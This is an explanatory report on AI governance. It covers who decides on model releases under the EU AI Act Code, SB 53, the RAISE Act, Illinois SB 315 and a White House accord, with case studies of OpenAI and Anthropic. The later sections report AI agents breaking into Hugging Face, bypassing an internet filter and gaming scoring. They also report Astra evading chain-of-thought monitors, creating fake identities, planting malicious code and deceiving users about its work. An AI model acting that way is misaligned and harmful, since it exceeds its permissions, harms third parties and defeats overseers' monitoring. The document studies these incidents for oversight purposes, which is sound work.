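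Employees who don't trust their company's channels can go to the AI Office. In 2025, the Code's drafters recommended that the AI Office set up a channel for whistleblowers, and by August 2026 it had. People who work with a developer can report anonymously through a secure inbox, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Members of the public have fewer options, because the general complaints tool doesn't cover model developers' duties and a separate channel serves only companies that build products on someone else's model.

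### Who decides whether to go ahead

The Code requires signatories to decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable, but does not specify who makes the decision. Under Measure 4.2, they may proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must first take appropriate measures, including holding back or withdrawing the model where necessary, adding protections and then reassessing the risks.

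Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them. For the main risks, it must use measurable tiers based on what models can do. These risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The company must also leave a safety margin for errors, such as tests that underestimate a model's capabilities.

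In one respect, this is firmer than Anthropic's current policy, which no longer has a general rule of this kind. An RSO who considered a model's risks unacceptable could argue that training it, using it internally or releasing it would break a promise Anthropic made when it signed the Code. The strength of this argument would depend on Anthropic's own criteria, and the RSO might have to persuade the chief executive that the model failed them.

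The Code requires every signatory to have a Framework, its name for a safety framework, that describes how the company allocates responsibility for assessing and reducing systemic risks. The Framework must also state whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to proceed and, if so, how. The company must confirm the Framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. Confirming it means obtaining whatever approvals the company's own rules require, so the chief executive's signature could be enough.

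The company also writes a Model Report for each model that describes how it made the decision to proceed. If OpenAI's chief executive released a model against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI would presumably have to mention this in an honest report, though its own framework doesn't require that disclosure.

The company gives the AI Office its unredacted Framework within five business days of confirming it. It normally provides the Model Report by the day the model goes on the market, and may redact the report only where national security law requires this. If the Office believes that the company is acting in good faith, the Office can accept a short interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. The Office can therefore see who made a decision, but often only after customers have started using the model. The company publishes a summary only where this is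 necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, test models itself, demand changes and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026), and it can restrict access to a model (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). In September, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in connection with specific incidents (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

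The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks a company could suffer more from having to stop using a system until it can prove compliance than from a one-off penalty.

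The Commission would find it hard to punish a company just for breaking the separation rule, because it enforces the Act, and Article 55 doesn't mention chief risk officers or who may run research. A company whose monitor has a conflict of interest could argue that it still assesses and reduces its risks properly. The AI Office would more likely treat the conflict as a reason to look harder at the company's risk assessments.

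### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler is probably right, since his firm represents developers of general-purpose AI models. One set of requests went to leading developers and covered security, outside testing, and monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

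In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their models' attacks on other organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays the Euronews report without having verified it, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

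The Commission seems not to have opened a formal investigation by 9 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that day quoted Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that requests for information always come first and that investigations are also possible.

All the companies had answered the August requests by 6 November, when the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents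 (AI systems that act on their own) were doing. Under the Code, the executives who own the risks also manage the response to serious incidents. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, so the deadline does not cover breaches they haven't noticed.

No question made public so far is about who holds which responsibility. The question about changed practices comes closest, because a company might answer it by describing a new role or committee.

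Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers testing, which is when the models escaped. Some argue that the Act's research exemption excludes it. If they are right, the Commission could still act on models that are on the market, but it would have little legal power over what happens before release. The Code covers a model's whole life, including development, so signatories have promised more than the law would then require. An executive who wanted to halt a dangerous training run could still cite the Code, but the threat of a fine would be much weaker.

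The Commission doesn't appear to have fined anyone or restricted a model by early December 2026. In a November open letter, several campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to use every available measure, from testing models to fines and removal from the market (summarised in Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They also argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify those claims.

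A Framework can state that a chief risk officer independently monitors a model's risks, and a Model Report can state that she was satisfied. To find out whether anyone listened to her, an official would have to read the internal records and talk to the people involved. This work takes staff, and when the drafters published the Code, they wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team for the Act to 200.

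## What California and other American rules require

California's SB 53 does not require an AI developer to name a responsible officer. But if a developer creates such a role in the framework it publishes under the law, it must honour that commitment, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. New York's law is similar. From 2028, Illinois will also require outside auditors to assess how much power a developer's senior safety staff have.

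### What developers must publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates, and that have trained or started training a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. This computing threshold is ten times the EU's.

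Each of them must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of one of three kinds:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
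- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that damages its users' friendships falls outside this definition, although OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could hold one back.

SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company approaches ten subjects. The ninth, in section 22757.12(a)(9), is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". A company could cover it by describing an officer with a veto, a compliance department or a monthly meeting. The fourth is how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house, but SB 53 doesn't specify who should make that decision. By comparison, Commitment 8 of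 the EU's Code of Practice divides the work of managing risk into four responsibilities and suggests who should hold each.

There is a case for letting companies choose their own arrangements. Anthropic relies on an officer and OpenAI on a committee, so requiring one model could have forced the other company to reorganize for little benefit. The California Legislature also said it intended "to create more transparency", which a description of the arrangement can provide. But a company with a weak arrangement complies as long as it describes the arrangement accurately.

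### When a company skips its own officer's approval

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. If the framework includes a safety role that the company created voluntarily, maintaining that role can become a legal duty.

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue has a framework that requires its chief safety officer to approve every new model before release. She refuses to approve one because she thinks its protections against helping people make biological weapons are too weak. The chief executive releases it anyway.

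1. The company has broken its own framework. California's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty for that without showing that anyone came to harm, though the size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation is.
2. By the time of the release, the company must also publish a report that summarises the steps it took to fulfil the framework. If it claims to have followed the framework, it breaks a separate ban on materially false or misleading statements. If it admits that the approval is missing, it hands the Attorney General the evidence.
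3. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the two violations together could cost the company $2 million. It earns that much in about 53 minutes.

The EU's maximum fine for a company of that size is hundreds of times larger. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, so a court would have to decide whether each additional day on the market counts as a new violation.

The release would still be valid, so SB 53 doesn't give the officer a true approval right. The company could be fined for ignoring her, but the fine is small for a company of this size. Bad publicity and a lawsuit by the state might worry the chief executive more.

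Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so enforcement depends largely on whether that office learns of a violation and thinks the case is worth bringing.

The framework's wording matters just as much. If it promised only that the chief executive would consult the officer, he could release the model after hearing her objection and still comply fully. OpenAI's chief executive would be in this position if he rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

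This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer can be penalized for overriding an officer's veto only if it gave an officer that power. I don't know of a company that weakened a role for this reason, but a cautious lawyer would point out the risk.

A company can also change the promise, but it must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The chief executive could therefore remove the approval requirement, release the model the next day, and publish the change up to four weeks later. He would still have to explain the change publicly, which no California law required before SB 53, and doing so soon after a launch would be awkward.

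### Anthropic's two documents

It is unclear whether SB 53 protects the powers of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, because Anthropic wrote a separate document for the law, the Frontier Compliance Framework. The Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the officer's duties, is what Anthropic calls "our voluntary framework". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic outlined the Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, before any other major developer had detailed its plans.

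According to Anthropic, its compliance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. It explains how the company tests models for these dangers, protects model weights and responds to incidents. The officer's approval is clearly enforceable only to the extent that the framework requires it. If the framework mentioned only "senior leadership," the company would be free to change who approves what.

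The Attorney General might argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy also counts as a framework under SB 53. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, and the policy fits that description well. Anthropic would reply that it has already designated another document as its framework and that the policy is voluntary. I would guess that Anthropic has the stronger argument, because companies would make fewer extra promises if the state punished them for doing so.

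The ban on false statements is a firmer basis for a penalty. It covers any materially false or misleading statement, in any document, about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic published a Risk Report that said the officer had approved it when he had refused, the company could be penalized even if the Responsible Scaling Policy has no legal force. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

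When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would require companies to "be publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks or face monetary penalties". That is accurate, but each company chooses which commitments go into its framework. At OpenAI, the bill would at most protect the Head of Preparedness's right to propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework.

### Protection for staff who speak up

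SB 53's whistleblower chapter may help a safety officer more than its penalties do. It protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

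A responsible scaling officer is almost certainly a covered employee, and so are the people who test models for dangerous abilities. A salesperson who overhears something alarming is not covered, though California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations. Outside evaluators and the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are not employees, so the chapter doesn't appear to cover them.

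A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. She needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The chief safety officer in the example above could rely on the second ground, because skipping her approval broke the framework. She wouldn't have to prove that the model was dangerous, which could take months of testing.

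If the company dismissed her for reporting, she could sue. She would first have to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company would then have to prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge could order a temporary remedy, such as giving her the job back, and an appeal wouldn't suspend the order.

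An officer who only declines to sign may not have this protection, since a refusal isn't obviously a report. If she writes to the chief executive that the release would break the framework, that probably is a report, because the chief executive is her superior, so it would be sensible to put every refusal in writing.

SB 53 doesn't settle who can remove Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, but it makes one motive for removal legally risky.

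Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. Employees need only believe in good faith that their information points to a danger or a violation. The company must update them every month on its investigation and what it has done in response, so the channel has to let the company reply without knowing who they are.

At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. Anthropic already promises its board a quarterly update, which this rule makes a legal duty for complaints about the chief executive.

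However, SB 53 does not specify who investigates in the meantime. It could be a lawyer who reports to the person accused.

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual, anonymized summary of the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. Outsiders may learn roughly how often safety staff report concerns to the state, but not which companies they work for.

### The bills that did require a senior person

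California came close to requiring a named role in 2024. SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, would have required developers to designate senior personnel to make sure that staff and contractors followed the company's safety protocol. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would also have signed a statement of compliance for the Attorney General each year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their use was, so the veto is weak evidence of his view of named roles.

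In June 2025, New York's legislature approved a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that required a developer's safety protocol to, among other things, "designate senior personnel responsible for ensuring compliance", according to the National Law Review. Law firm A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives the same interpretation. New York later withdrew this requirement.

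Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, having negotiated changes to it with lawmakers. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the original text with one modelled closely on SB 53. Where the original referred to designated senior personnel, the amended version uses California's phrase "internal governance practices". Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle these practices, which is slightly stricter than California's wording. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

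Large developers operating in New York will have to give the state the names of three contacts. The main contact must answer the state's questions about the law and could be a junior lawyer with no authority over models.

Similar laws in California and New York make compliance simpler, and a company may be less likely to fight rules it already follows elsewhere. New York gave up the clearest American rule on named roles to make its law similar to California's. It may recover part of that rule later, because the new office that will run the law, inside the Department of Financial Services, can consider additional reporting and publication requirements. The office could, for instance, try to make developers publish who approves a release.

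### Illinois and the question of power

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, unlike the laws in California and New York, requires annual independent audits.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies to publish a framework and hire an auditor starting on 1 January 2028. The auditor must examine the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementation. SB 1047 had almost the same phrase in its audit rules.

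"Empowerment" is the important word, because a company can designate an officer without giving her any power. To judge whether she has any, an auditor would have to ask who can dismiss her, whether a release needs her consent, and what happened the last time she objected. At Anthropic, the auditor should ask what happens when the officer and the chief executive disagree. At OpenAI, the auditor would first have to work out which senior person to assess.

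The act doesn't explicitly require a company to designate anyone. An auditor would criticize, in the audit report, a developer that had no senior person in charge, but the company would face a penalty only if it had also broken its framework or another duty.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on its findings. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to do so on the developer's premises and without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact only for reasons such as trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Avoiding embarrassment isn't a permitted reason, so a finding that the chief executive had overruled the safety officer should normally stay in.

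How useful these audits are will depend on the auditors. No established profession audits AI developers yet, and an accountant could easily report that the officer has a job description and a budget without checking whether anyone listens to her. Companies will also choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee is fixed.

Illinois's penalties are the same as New York's, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois has copied most of California's whistleblower rules, while New York's RAISE Act has none. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts, whereas California lets covered employees sue over retaliation.

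### The White House accord

The federal government has no comparable law, but on 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes:

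1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that it doesn't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An "independent committee of the board of directors" that oversees the controls, receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

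The accord therefore calls for a named committee but not a named person. None of the three state laws calls for such a committee. Its task resembles oversight in the EU's Code. Nothing in the four layers explicitly lets the committee stop a release, but since it must ensure that the company fixes a problem, it could reasonably ask the company to delay the release until the problem is fixed.

The change would be largest at Meta, where an unnamed leadership team decides on releases. OpenAI can point to its Safety and Security Committee, which can already halt releases. Anthropic would probably have to designate a new committee, since its trust isn't part of the board and its Risk Reports go to all the directors. Whether a committee qualified would depend largely on what "independent" means, and one that included the company's president would be unlikely to qualify.

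The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, so each company can pick an evaluator and agree on what to examine (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

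State law may nevertheless give the accord some force. A signatory that never set up a board committee would break only a moral promise. But if it told the public that an independent committee was overseeing its catastrophic risks when none was, California could treat this as a false statement about how it manages those risks. New York and Illinois could do the same from January 2027.

The signatories also agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A federal law along these lines could require every large developer to have a board committee. It could also override the state laws, in which case the effect on named roles would depend on whether Congress kept a penalty for companies that break their own frameworks.

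### Who is personally liable

None of these rules makes a safety officer, chief executive or director personally liable for a decision about a model. The penalties in California, New York and Illinois apply to the developer.

| Rule | Must the developer designate a responsible senior person? | Who pays for a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Yes | Never took effect |
| SB 53 (California) | No | The developer, up to $1 million per violation |
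| RAISE Act, original version | Yes | Replaced in March 2026 |
| RAISE Act, amended version | No, only contacts for inquiries | The developer, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Not directly, but auditors assess it | The developer, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | No, but a board committee and an internal team | Nobody |

New York and Illinois define a developer as a "person" who trains a frontier model, and "person" includes individuals. In theory, a very rich individual who trained such a model alone could be a developer, but an employee who approves a model on a company's behalf is not.

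An early draft of SB 1047 came closer to personal liability because it would have made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, a crime for which an individual can go to prison. Legislators took this out before they passed the bill, after the industry objected. Under SB 315, the only person who must sign anything about a developer's compliance is the outside auditor who leads the audit.

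Other laws still apply, so an officer who lied to investors about a model's safety could face a fraud case. But an officer who honestly approved a dangerous model after a careless review would face little legal risk under the three state laws.

Personal liability might make an officer more careful, and it would give her a good reason to resist a chief executive who wanted her to hurry. But it could also punish an officer who can only advise for a decision that someone else made. New York's law leaves a developer free to argue that another person was responsible for a harm, and a company could try to use this to blame its own safety officer. A legislature that wants to hold these officers personally liable would first have to make sure they have the power to block such decisions.

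## What the roles did when releases and training were in question

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training for safety reasons, and OpenAI held back a model it had planned to release. Named safety roles exist for decisions like these, but the companies mostly write "we paused" or "we determined", so it is hard to tell whether an officer or a committee forced any of the decisions on unwilling management. The clearest disputes over a safety gate are older, and they are publicly known because former OpenAI insiders later talked about them.

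### The Deployment Safety Board

Before OpenAI had a Safety and Security Committee, it shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its largest investor. The board had members from both companies and was supposed to review major new models before release. Between late 2022 and November 2023, several disputes arose over whether a product had gone through this review.

Microsoft tested a new version of its search engine, Bing, in India in late 2022. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that it had done so without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the trial had used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. It later acknowledged that the trial had used an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed it.

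According to *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. In 2023, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's legal department thought GPT-4 Turbo did not need the safety board's review. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who did not know where Altman had got that idea.

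These episodes were among the reasons the directors stopped trusting Altman, whom they dismissed in November 2023. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. The two explanations are compatible, since a director can believe that GPT-4 Turbo is harmless and still object to an executive who misreports a safety review.

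The safety board's weakness was that someone else could decide whether a release needed its approval. The directors also had no routine way to see what it had approved, and Toner found out only because she asked. The board's rules and minutes are not public, so outsiders can't judge whether GPT-4 Turbo was legitimately exempt.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026).

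METR investigated the incident and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test would score them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out.

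OpenAI was not trying to release anything, so its pre-release checks did not apply. The Preparedness Framework requires protections during development only for Critical models. The Safety and Security Committee's approval right covers model development, but OpenAI has not said whether anyone asked the committee about a test like this one.

If the committee had reviewed the plans for ExploitGym in June, it would have had little reason to object, because nobody had yet measured how often Sol would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. After the breach, OpenAI built a test for this from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with planted targets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Sol, without the protections that customers' versions have, went after the planted targets in 56% of these tests.

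OpenAI also believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that its production safeguards would have prevented the breach. If so, OpenAI had weaker safeguards around the agents it was testing than around those working for customers. Altman called the episode the company's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*.

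### The August and September pauses

After the breach, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of the training for its next model, Astra. OpenAI says it paused "certain frontier training", but Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* reports that the company paused much of its model development. Smaller work then continued under stricter controls.

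OpenAI kept some larger reinforcement learning runs on hold for longer. In these runs, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI restarted the biggest run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

OpenAI could pause training whenever it liked, but if the committee's approval right covers training runs, it would have needed the committee's consent to restart on 28 August. OpenAI has published what it changed in the training environment, but its statement on the restart doesn't name the person or body that judged the changes sufficient.

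In late September OpenAI announced another, wider pause, saying it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. News agencies disagreed about the cause. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

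OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. That condition is stricter than the two weeks in August because it has no end date, but its effect depends on who has to be confident. If only the chief executive does, the condition adds nothing to his existing power to start and stop training, but if the committee does too, it can keep him from resuming.

### GPT-6 Astra

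OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking and released it to selected customers on 3 September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company had slowed the release in August to add protections. Astra was the first model that had to meet the framework's Critical requirements, so the people who approved it had no precedent to follow. OpenAI judged that its safeguards met the framework's open-ended requirement to sufficiently minimize the risk.

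OpenAI published much of the evidence. In its tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. In the tests with planted targets, Astra never pursued the targets. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

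These are large improvements, but the approver still has to make a judgement. If 8.5% of attempts to trick Astra succeed, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰). For Sol, the chance would be more than 99%. OpenAI runs other filters on top of the model's own refusals, so the true figure is lower, though OpenAI's posts don't include a combined one. The perfect result on planted targets doesn't rule out misbehaviour either, because a model that never misbehaves in 100 tests could still misbehave about 3% of the time.

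However, Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read for signs of trouble. When testers told it to sabotage certain tasks, it could sometimes evade those monitors. OpenAI disclosed this at launch. Six days later, it revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to stress that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not prove the model reliable in other settings.

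On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute published results that cast doubt on OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model. Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, quotes the institute's finding that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks "at a higher rate" than earlier OpenAI models. Inside the simulation, Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and delivered malicious code to public projects. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) puts the rate of completed attacks at 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off.

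Astra often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, though Robert Kirk of the institute pointed out that it also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI tested whether Astra obeyed explicit restrictions, while the institute observed what it did when it had room to improvise. The institute tested a pre-release version, so it matters whether anyone at OpenAI had these results when approving the launch, but OpenAI's launch posts don't make that clear.

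OpenAI's two posts about the launch don't settle who approved it, and neither mentions the Safety and Security Committee. If the committee had the final say on Astra, as a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch claimed, it must at least have let the release go ahead. It could have held a vote, attached conditions that explain part of the delay, or read a summary and raised no objection.

Governments had even less to do with the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that US officials had reviewed the model and requested no changes. But under an executive order from June, this review is voluntary and cannot lead to a refusal. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) points out that there was no approval to withhold. The European Commission's powers over Astra began only once the model was on the market.

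Astra did have to meet one new requirement inside OpenAI. Before staff could use it widely as a coding agent, it had to pass alignment tests that could block its use, then go through a period of restricted use. OpenAI paused internal work that did not comply with its new safeguards until the work complied. OpenAI describes these rules in the system card but does not name anyone who judges the results.

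### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its permissions or for telling users honestly what work it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also reports a trade-off that Jain described, in which a model trained to stay in bounds may give up too easily on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 gave up less easily than earlier models.

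According to Jackson, it had scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than its predecessors. OpenAI plans to keep using the same underlying model for later versions of GPT-6.

This is the best example on record of a developer holding back a model that was nearly ready. The decision hurt OpenAI somewhat: the announcement came a day before DevDay, its developer event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. The bar that Jain mentioned does not appear to be one of the framework's thresholds, which cover weapons, hacking and AI research. It is closer to the broader safety concerns over which the Safety and Security Committee can halt a model that the framework would allow.

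It is unknown whether the committee was involved in the decision, and neither Jain's published remarks nor the CBS report mentions it. Jain, who announced the decision, runs a department and is not a director. That is little evidence that management made the decision, because the committee's proceedings are confidential and OpenAI would probably send its head of safety systems to explain alignment results even if the committee had insisted on the decision.

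Paul Christiano had been on the committee for 19 days by then. When the OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment, it praised people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". The timing alone is very weak evidence that his arrival influenced the decision.

Management also had its own reasons to hold back. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that Alabama had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had also paused its training again days before. Jackson reports signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. Another model that exceeded its permissions could have harmed OpenAI more than a late launch.

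### Anthropic changes a standard before Claude Opus 4

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic published version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which narrowed the security requirements of the ASL-3 standard. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the stronger ASL-3 protections.

The ASL-3 Security Standard protects the model's weights from theft, including possible theft by Anthropic's own employees. Before version 2.2, the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled engineer working for a foreign intelligence service, from the threats the standard had to protect against. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. It defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access.

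For example, the standard's earlier wording seems to have covered an engineer who can ask for an hour on the servers that run Claude and who wants to sell a copy to a criminal gang. Version 2.2 did not cover him, but Anthropic still promised robust controls against employees without such access, who have fewer chances to steal the weights.

Anthropic called this "a minor revision" in its change log, and that description has some merit. Defending against people who need access to do their jobs is very hard, and the standard already excluded state programmes that target Anthropic through compromised insiders. Anthropic also published the change itself.

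The timing still matters because the Responsible Scaling Officer's job, then held by Jared Kaplan, included proposing changes to the policy and deciding with the chief executive whether the protections met the standard. He therefore probably helped both to rewrite the standard and to judge whether Anthropic had met it.

If the protections had fallen short of the old wording, Anthropic would have needed interim measures that were just as reliable, and it isn't obvious how a quick fix could have stopped an insider whom the full standard could not. Failing that, Anthropic had committed to deleting the model's weights. Changing a footnote was much easier than either. Anthropic has not disclosed whether the protections would have met the earlier wording, which would show whether the change was a clarification or a way to avoid these commitments.

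In this case, Kaplan explained the decision publicly. He told Time magazine that Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help novices make biological weapons, so it applied the stronger protections as a precaution. The policy required this, since Anthropic had to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise. The rule made the company more careful, but that same month Anthropic loosened some of the precautions the policy required. There is no sign that Kaplan and the chief executive disagreed about either decision.

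Anthropic faced a similar judgement in February 2026, when it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for AI research. A model reached the threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

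Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on the company, so on a strict reading, growing doubt should have counted against it. Anthropic responded by publishing a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage. The report did much of what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold, so the practical difference may have been small. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the rules Anthropic had applied in making the decision.

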